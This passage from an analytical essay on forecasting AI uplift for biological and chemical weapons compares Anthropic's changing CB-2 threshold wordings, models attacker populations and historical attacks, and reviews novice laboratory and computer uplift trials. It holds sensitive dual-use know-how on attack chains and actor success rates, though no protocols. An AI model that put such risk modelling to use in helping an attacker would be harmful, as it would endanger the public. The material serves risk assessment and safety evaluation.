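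### How Anthropic's higher threshold changed

Anthropic has used three main wordings for the higher threshold since March 2025, when it called the threshold CBRN-4. The second appeared in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the third in May 2026. The July changelog lists no further change.

| Version | Team | What the AI must do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Substantially uplift their ability to develop weapons | No minimum |
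| February 2026 | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them get and deploy new weapons | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Substitute for scarce expertise, from design to deployment | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

The appendix to the 2025 policy defined the threshold, for the time being, as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The entry-level team was the one getting help, and the state-backed team was the standard it had to reach. This complicates the apparent change in attacker from a state to a team.

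A footnote in the current version, the July policy, also mentions recent PhDs. Its example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international programs. Other footnotes suggest that the world-leading specialists might number in the hundreds, and that the comparison might be with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. The wording has changed from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced", but the budget is still small for a state and, by Righetti's ranges, better fits an established terrorist group.

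In February the threshold covered only weapons that threatened far more damage than COVID-19. Since May it has also covered weapons that could cause another pandemic of the same size. Anthropic's analysis still concentrates on worse events. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report anticipates potential damage at least ten times that of COVID-19.

The same report suggests that Anthropic has few attackers in mind. By Mowshowitz's account, it puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates he reports are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.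 Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, but ten is still far fewer than the 20 million people with science and engineering degrees in Righetti's model, who are roughly the people CB-1 describes.

### Was the change a clarification or a revision?

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says the May 2026 update "revises" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later, the company calls the change a clarification of what it intended the earlier threshold to mean, according to an excerpt in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic adds that its arguments that past models didn't cross the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

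Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can rewrite a rule to better express what it always meant. But the card's second claim covers only past models that were below the old threshold, so a later model might still cross the old threshold without crossing the new one.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the team's chances of success without and with AI, and let pₛ be its chance if it recruited a world-leading specialist instead. The February wording, "significantly help", depends on how p₁ compares with p₀. The May wording, "functionally substitute", depends on how p₁ compares with pₛ. If, for illustration, p₀ is 5%, p₁ is 15% and pₛ is 40%, the AI model triples the team's chances, which most people would call significant help, but it adds only 10 of the 35 percentage points that a specialist would add. If the weapon is harmful enough, the model crosses the February threshold but not the May one.

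Changes in the team and the required harm produce other disagreements. The table applies each wording to three hypothetical models.

| What the model does | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatly improves an expert team's chances of making a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a specialist | Probably crosses, if the team is a state program | Crosses | Doesn't cross |
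| Replaces a specialist in developing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Probably crosses | Doesn't cross | Crosses |
| Greatly speeds up a state program that already employs the specialists it needs | Crosses | Probably crosses, if the weapon is far worse than COVID-19 | Doesn't cross |

Claude Mythos 5 resembles the first of these. Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also judged the model too weak at open-ended ideas, and at recovering from critical errors, to replace most kinds of world-class expert. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

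In February, the first of Anthropic's new series of risk assessments, its *Risk Report* (2026), judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to already well-resourced actors in making new weapons. Anthropic could no longer argue this for Mythos 5, so the decision rested on whether the model could substitute for a specialist. The difference between the two tests is even clearer in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says the report accepts that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but holds that they do not meet the new threshold.

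For forecasting purposes, the change is a revision rather than a clarification, because the two tests require different amounts of help, even if they give the same result for Mythos 5. That model might not have crossed the February threshold either, since Anthropic's statement about it concerns new weapons but doesn't say that they would be far worse than COVID-19.

It probably mattered less for safety. Anthropic added filters to Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, to restrict frontier biology research, even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a harmless model meets it, and to take precautions with a dangerous model that technically falls below one. He also argues that the bar for rewriting thresholds should be much higher than it is. A resolver, by contrast, must apply the words as written.

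### Unable to rule out, treated as crossing, found to cross

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model crosses a threshold. It can't rule out crossing, and it may decide to treat the model as if it had crossed, because unnecessary protections would do less harm than missing ones. But it would not announce that it had found the model to be over the threshold. A forecasting question about this model could therefore resolve yes if it uses "can't rule out" or "treat as if," and no if it uses "found."

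Anthropic's 2025 policy linked the first two events. To keep a model under ordinary protections, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had reached it, as it did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A resolver for the Metaculus question about a "reported" score of High would have to decide whether "treated as High" counts.

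Anthropic was still in this position on CB-1 in 2026. It said it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes the threshold, and treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeats the doubt and says it "conservatively treated" earlier models this way. It adds that once the relevant protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore never make a firm finding, and a question on whether it will *find* that a model crosses CB-1 could resolve no year after year while the models become far more useful to an attacker.

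A developer's risk rating reflects protections and access as well as ability, so it can differ greatly from a measure of ability alone. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example. According to The Next Web, the report describes platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms, and roughly 50,000 people had access. Many of the vendors who vetted these people couldn't have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", in the report's words. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

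Even so, Anthropic revised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low six months later, because it had learned that more people could have used the models without filters. The models' abilities had not changed. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the rating published in February, only for Anthropic to withdraw it. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's position for CB-1 was that protections made the catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

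### The evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision

Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, despite modest gains over Mythos 5. It cited the model's weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration (its confidence didn't match its accuracy) and tendency to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. The last weakness matters more for some attackers than for others. A world-leading specialist might notice such a mistake and correct it, but the team CB-2 describes has no such specialist, so the mistake is more likely to ruin its project.

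Much of the evidence came from experts who worked with the model on attack scenarios and then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, the kind of person CB-2 describes. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4.

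*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2 but points out that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemical weapons. With so few people, the absence of a 4 is weak evidence. If one in five qualified experts would give the model a 4, the chance that none of three randomly chosen experts does so is 0.8³, or 51%. With nine experts it is still 13%. The chemists also disagreed about whether the model was a competent colleague or no help at all, which suggests that the result depends heavily on whom Anthropic asked. The weaknesses that reviewers documented, such as errors of scale and invented figures, support the decision better than the scores do.

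The review also questions an automated test in which Anthropic compared the model with human specialists at designing RNA sequences. The model could use one million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), which would cost $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1, the version with safeguards. The review estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. The small budget matters more for CB-2 than it would for CB-1, because a team with millions of dollars would be unlikely to stop at $50. The test may therefore show what the model can do for a much poorer attacker than the one the threshold describes.

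Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, including those from autonomous AI. The review found no sign that Anthropic had done the same for chemical and biological risks, or that any outsider had checked the unpublished evidence for the CB-2 decision. A resolver who doubted the decision would have little besides Anthropic's own account to check it against.

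## How many attackers of each kind are there, and how often have they succeeded?

A capability threshold describes how much a model would help one kind of attacker. To turn that help into a number of attacks, a forecaster also needs to know how many such attackers exist and how often they try:

expected successful attacks per year = Σ N(g) × a(g) × p(g)

N(g) is the number of people or groups in population *g*, a(g) is the average number of attempts each makes in a year, and p(g) is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 20 groups each try once a decade and a quarter of attempts succeed, the expected number of successes per year is 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5, or one every two years. AI can change a as well as p, so for each population it adds N × (a₁p₁ − a₀p₀) expected successes per year, where the subscript 0 refers to the baseline and 1 to the world with AI. A laboratory trial measures only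 p, and usually only part of it.

### Numbers against skill

In an online debate about whether novices or experts matter more, one participant assumed that one person in a million would want to kill millions if given the opportunity. With 300 million Americans and 200,000 biology PhDs, that gives 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous PhDs. The two groups would account for the same number of expected successful attacks only if a PhD's chance of success were 1,500 times a novice's. If PhDs succeed 20% of the time, novices account for more once a novice's chance of success exceeds 1 in 7,500.

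This assumes that intent is equally common in both groups. Righetti doubts this, because people with the right training are more aware of the option and more likely to think they would succeed. In his model, attempts are 30 times more common among PhDs in laboratory biology than in the least trained group. The median answers in the expert survey he draws on imply a ratio of about 100, although he considers some individual forecasts unreasonably high.

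The table shows what happens if each of the 300 novices and each of the PhDs tries once. It uses Righetti's guesses for the chance of successfully making a virus in a laboratory, which are 20% for PhDs and 0.1% for the least trained.

| Intent among PhDs, relative to novices | Dangerous PhDs | Break-even ratio of success | Successes, PhDs | Successes, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
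| 30 times | 6 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 times | 20 | 15 | 4 | 0.3 |

PhDs rank above novices if intent is more than 7.5 times as common among PhDs. Intent could also be rarer among PhDs, if years of supervised work deter or expose people who want to do harm, and that would widen the novices' lead. The ranking depends on how common intent is in each group, and nobody has good data on that.

Some people who want to kill millions may never try. The 300 novices are people who might act if they could, while a(g) counts attempts per year, and the public record contains far fewer than 300 a year. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people would be motivated if it became widely available. If so, a would rise along with p. Second Thoughts'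 *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so an attacker still has little reason to choose biology. Both could be right, since AI might increase the total number of violent attempts without increasing the share that are biological.

Even N, the number of potential attackers, depends on how the attacker is defined. The debate's figure of 200,000 includes people with any kind of biology PhD in the United States, while Righetti's narrower count is only 150,000 people worldwide. He starts with the roughly 2,600 Americans a year who earn PhDs involving laboratory work with cells and microbes, and discounts older graduates whose skills may have faded. He then keeps the 60% or so who could afford equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, scales up to the rest of the world and adjusts the result against private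 estimates.

### What lone actors, groups and states have done

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, are the deadliest biological attack attributed to a lone actor. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that participants in a project with Swiss life scientists pointed to the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax for the US Army, sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

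The doubts affect the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined population over a defined period. If the FBI was right, the case shows what an expert with a government laboratory can do and is almost no evidence about novices. If it was wrong, the sender might have belonged to a group or had help from a state, and the most lethal attack in the lone-actor category would no longer belong there.

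Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of an organised group. The cult failed several times to produce effective biological agents, including anthrax. It also tried and failed to spray the bacterium that causes botulism, and Righetti gives contamination in its home-made equipment as a plausible reason. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had scientists, premises and tens of millions of dollars, so money and expertise were evidently not enough for biological weapons at the time. In 1984 a less ambitious group, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, which made about 750 people ill but killed nobody. Whether groups have succeeded with biological attacks therefore depends on whether causing illness without deaths counts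 as success.

State programs have a much better record of making weapons. The Soviet program was the largest known, at an estimated $35 billion. Righetti cites estimates of $700 million for the United States, $80 million for Iraq and $30 million for South Africa. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Soviet scientists developed agents that were more virulent, more resistant to treatment and harder to diagnose than natural ones. The program's deadliest known release was an accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not acknowledge the military cause until 1992.

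States have also used such weapons deliberately. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and Rhodesia's chemical and biological program killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. For states, N is small and the chance of building a weapon is high. How often a state uses a weapon or loses control of it is uncertain, and an AI's scientific ability may hardly affect this. A question about successful state attacks would have a very different base rate from one about successful state weapons development.

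### What the datasets can support

Datasets of smaller incidents give larger numbers. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, hosted by the University of Maryland, lists 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon. Righetti breaks them down as follows.

| Attempts | Number | Obtained a weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| With biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
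| By individuals with biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Subtracting the rows lets us compare individuals with everyone else. With biological agents, everyone else succeeded in 16 of 82 attempts, or 20%, about the same rate as individuals. With all other agents, everyone else succeeded 54% of the time and individuals 32%. Belonging to an organisation apparently helped with chemistry but not with biology, which fits Aum's experience. Success here means obtaining a weapon, whether or not it was used or hurt anyone.

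Of the 48 biological attempts by individuals, only 13 involved something other than a toxin. Toxins such as ricin can kill but cannot spread from person to person, so a forecaster who uses all 48 attempts to set a base rate for lone actors starting epidemics is mostly counting attempted poisonings. A dataset of biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, which Righetti also cites, records only nine deaths, including the five from the anthrax letters.

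Rates estimated from so few cases are imprecise. Ten successes in 48 attempts is an observed rate of 21%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 34%. When an event has never happened, the record rules out only high rates. No lone actor is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic in the past 50 years, which is statistically compatible with any annual chance up to about 6%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 93% if the true chance were 0.15% a year, and 61% if it were 1% a year. The historical record therefore can't distinguish Righetti's estimate for today from his estimate for a world with much more helpful AI.

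Counts of attackers are too low because some attempts stay secret. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some of the specialists Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. Police have no general duty to report plots they stop, and a person who tries in private and gives up usually leaves no record. Failed attempts are easier to miss than successful ones, so the success rate among known attempts probably overstates the true rate.

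Hoaxes have the opposite effect. If a database counts an envelope of harmless powder as an attempted attack, the number of attempts rises and the success rate falls. If a database with ten successes in 48 attempts added 52 hoaxes, its success rate would fall from 21% to 10%, although no real attacker had become less capable.

Errors in the number of attempts cancel out of the baseline, because a × p is the number of successes per attacker per year, but they do not cancel when the forecast includes AI's effect. Suppose AI raises the success rate of ricin attempts by ten percentage points. That means one extra success every 33 years if there are 0.3 attempts a year, or one every year if there are ten. Two forecasters who agree on the trial results and on every known attack could therefore still differ by a factor of 33 in how many extra successes they predict.

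### Biohackers, postdocs and governments

With so few cases to count, some researchers model the attack instead. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat it as a chain of steps from intent to the release of a pathogen, and the actor has to pass every one. They describe actors by a single quantity, power, which combines skill and resources. Powerful actors are rare, and their numbers follow a power law. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. For a chain of n equally hard steps, the expected successes from actors of power x are proportional to:

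x^(−α) × f(x)^n

α sets how quickly the number of actors falls as their power increases, and f(x) is the chance of passing one step. Raising f(x) to the power n cuts weak actors' chance of success by a much larger factor than strong actors'. The invented numbers below show the effect, assuming each actor makes one attempt.

| | 1 million biohackers | 10,000 postdocs | 10 governments |
|---|---|---|---|
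| Chance of passing each step | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Expected successes, 2 steps | 10,000 | 2,500 | 9.0 |
| Expected successes, 5 steps | 10 | 313 | 7.7 |
| Expected successes, 15 steps | Almost none | 0.3 | 4.6 |

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a powerful actor is the likeliest culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. This conclusion depends on how many steps an attack requires, because weak actors quickly become the likelier culprits as the number of steps falls. AI could reduce that number by doing some steps itself, and it could also improve the odds at every step. If AI raised the biohackers' chance of success from 10% to 40% at each of five steps, their expected successes would rise from 10 to 10,240. If it did so at only one step, they would rise to 40. A trial that finds a fourfold gain on one task is therefore compatible with a very small or a very large change in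 the number of successful attacks.

The steps may also differ in difficulty, and then the hardest one largely determines who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. Spread depends mostly on the hosts and their surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's design, and laboratory animals are a poor guide. In his view, only a well-resourced actor who means to do harm could develop a new agent capable of a global catastrophe. Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says place most of the danger with weak actors. In their model, weak actors pose most of the danger only when the chain of steps is short, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests.

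His argument covers new agents and is much weaker for known ones, because natural outbreaks have already tested how well those spread. He accepts that smallpox could return through synthesis, but expects existing vaccines and knowledge to make an outbreak containable. He also argues that no AI, however intelligent, could predict spread when the necessary data don't exist. That is true by definition, but how much a better model could infer from existing data is an empirical question.

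### Righetti's estimate for lone actors

Righetti puts numbers on one population, lone wolves who want to cause an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities for each level of training:

- the number of people with that training and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus under good laboratory conditions
- the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, without being caught
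- the share who would put at least a month's effort into trying in a given year
- the chance that a release causes at least 10,000 deaths
- the expected deaths if it does

The middle four quantities contain the a and p of the basic sum. Righetti assumes that 67% of capable PhDs would overcome the practical obstacles, compared with 26% of everyone else. His summary tables label these percentages as the share caught or stopped, but his calculations use them as the share who succeed. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20% for everybody, which combines his doubts about whether known designs would spread, whether the attacker would choose one that does, and whether it would take hold.

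His estimates of laboratory success depend on how long attackers persist. From past terrorist plots and the expert survey, he infers that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8% a year. The median survey estimate of a science or engineering graduate's chance of making the virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. These figures imply that 85% of the successes would come from the few who worked for six months or more. An AI that only helped people after a year of practice would not help most would-be attackers, because they would already have given up.

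Righetti's main scenario adds his hypothetical AI coach, which doubles PhDs' laboratory success rate and raises everyone else's about tenfold. He also assumes the coach would double the rate of attempts among people without PhDs, because more would try if they expected to succeed. Multiplying his central guesses gives the risks below. The totals are close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from his simulations.

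| Population | Attempts per million people per year | Annual epidemic risk, baseline | With AI | Share of risk, baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 0.3, unchanged | 0.12% | 0.24% | 74% | 21% |
| Science and engineering bachelors | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.03% | 0.69% | 19% | 60% |
| Others | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 6% | 18% |
| Total | | 0.16% | 1.14% | | |

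PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk at baseline and a fifth with AI, so the most dangerous group of attackers changes within the same model. Nearly half of the increase in risk comes from the assumption that more people would try. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%, and no test of an AI model could show which figure is closer to the truth.

Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. They reach 52,000 in a more severe scenario, where AI or other tools also help identify viruses that could cause a pandemic. Nearly all of that further increase comes from deadlier epidemics, because the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%.

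Righetti's estimates of the annual risk are very uncertain. His 90% intervals overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to almost 13% with AI. When he raises only the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their rate of attempts to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000. The six experts who reviewed the model expected AI to have a smaller effect on people's ability than Righetti did. Their median estimate of how many people could make and use a virus rose to 350,000 with AI, compared with his 981,000.

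The rate of attempts is the weakest input to Righetti's model. Righetti's central guesses imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide at baseline, nearly all by people without PhDs. The Maryland database lists 13 non-toxin biological attempts by individuals over roughly 30 years, or 0.4 a year, and few of those people were trying to start an epidemic. Either most attempts leave no public trace, as with ricin, or the model's rate is too high.

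In his appendix, Righetti concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously attempt this in a given year, one-thirtieth of the rate his model uses for science and engineering graduates. Part of the gap may come from a slip in one of his comparisons. He calculates one known plot to assassinate a US president per 400 million people per year in the appendix, but gives 32 plots for the same number of people in the main text. In another comparison, he uses a list of organisations, including Aum, al-Qaeda and Islamic State, to estimate how often individuals would try.

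If we apply the appendix's rate to everyone without a PhD and still assume that AI doubles it, the annual risk is about 0.12% at baseline and 0.28% with AI. PhDs would then account for about 85% of the risk even with AI. Righetti's conclusion that AI matters mainly through people with less training therefore depends on a rate that his own evidence leaves uncertain by a factor of 30.

The estimate also leaves out organised groups and states. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes a warning from Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, that the focus on individuals leaves these groups and states "dangerously under-examined".

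### Why cyberattacks are easier to count

Cyberattacks happen often enough for statistics to be useful. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 covers more than 22,000 security incidents, including over 12,000 confirmed data breaches. If a stable process produced 10,000 incidents a year, chance would typically move the total by about 100, so a 10% rise would stand out within a year. If a kind of attack happens only once a decade, its frequency could double and no one would be able to tell for a generation.

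A success rate still can't be calculated from those totals. More than half of Verizon's incidents were breaches, but most failed attempts never become investigated incidents, and one automated program can probe thousands of systems in an hour. Attackers also hide who they are, and several criminal crews may share the same tools. An intelligence service may succeed because its victim never notices the attack.

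A forecaster can therefore use the number of victims to estimate the product N × a × p much better than any of its three factors. That estimate can show that attacks are rising, but the rise could mean that AI made novices more successful, attracted more of them, or let experienced crews attack more targets. Better reporting could also raise the victim count with no change in the attacks. For the most destructive outcomes, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks, there are as few cases as in biology.

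## What have trials found for novices and for trained scientists?

Unlike attack records, a controlled trial can isolate AI's effect on skill, because the researchers decide who gets the AI. They give one group an AI model and the internet, give a comparable group only the internet, and assign both the same task. The difference in results is the uplift for people like the participants, on that task, with the models available at the time.

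### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial of novices, with 153 participants over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in growing mammalian cells, in molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) or in a standard method of measuring genetic material. There was no limit on formal education, and about 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of these novices had studied biology but had little laboratory experience.

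Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Before starting, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

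The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The other head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
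| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a significant result among all participants, because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which makes a significant result by chance more likely, and did not adjust for this.

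### What nine successes can rule out

With only nine successes among 153 people, chance could have had a large effect on the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the interval for the ratio implies that the AI group's true rate could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points lower in the AI group to 6.9 points higher.

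The result is therefore good evidence for a no on a forecasting question about whether AI raised these novices' completion rate by at least ten percentage points, but it doesn't settle whether AI at least doubled the rate. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the test the researchers used. A true doubling would have produced about ten on average. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

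The trial looked large enough when it began because its designers had assumed that about 14 people (18.8%) would succeed with the internet alone and 31 (40.4%) with AI. But the tasks proved much harder than the pilot tests suggested. The designers would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers added an analysis after the trial that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated a 1.42-fold gain from AI on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence in the table only by coincidence. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because it was added after the trial.

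A forecaster also can't cube 1.42 to get the gain across the three core tasks. That would give 2.9, but the same model's estimate for the sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is probably because AI gave no visible help with finishing the cloning task and because the same able people tended to succeed at several tasks.

AI most consistently helped people get started and make progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, successful participants with AI also needed fewer attempts, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. An attacker who gets further without finishing has still failed, but the trial stopped after eight weeks. Someone with a year might turn the same head start into a finished product or get stuck at the same obstacle.

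### Where the novices went wrong

Poor bench skills explain fewer of the failures at cloning than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 people with AI had asked for the correct pieces of DNA but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 had apparently failed in the laboratory. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then checked the laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people had asked for a mixture of right and wrong pieces and then used wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method of joining them.

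This changes the estimate of how hard the bench work was. Twelve of the 56 people succeeded (21%), but 27 of the 44 who had seemed to fail at the bench had chosen a design that couldn't work, partly because their AI models often gave wrong advice about which pieces to use. Among the 29 who chose a workable design, 12 succeeded (41%). That rate may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. The counts cover only the AI group, so they help explain its failures but don't change the comparison with the internet group.

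A novice may discover a mistake in an AI's advice only after days of laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. If so, newer models may help novices more than the 2025 trial suggests, and a forecaster shouldn't treat its result as fixed.

People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Judging cell health is largely a visual skill, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, and people without it came to think it would have helped more.

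### A smaller laboratory trial

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. Their task, which took about three days, was to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024.

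Three of the five people with AI completed the work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. A second attempt added one success to each group. The paper gives the final total without AI as three of five, but its counts add up to two.

The pilot is also weak evidence of what a novice can do alone, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers had found an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video less useful, because its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Participants with o1 complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

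The Los Alamos team thought its task was too easy to reveal much, since most people without AI managed it with some help. Active Site's core sequence was too hard, and almost nobody finished it with or without AI. A trial of a given size detects uplift best when a few people in the control group succeed but most fail. The right difficulty depends on the participants, so a task that suits novices may be useless for testing scientists.

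### Novices at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested them on eight sets of biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. They defined novices as people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments.

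The study had two groups. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions from six of the tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding problems, typically one each, either with AI or without. Everyone could search the web. People with AI could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

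Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. The gain is too large and consistent to attribute to chance, and novices with AI did better on seven of the eight tests. The exception was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, so people without AI had less to search for.

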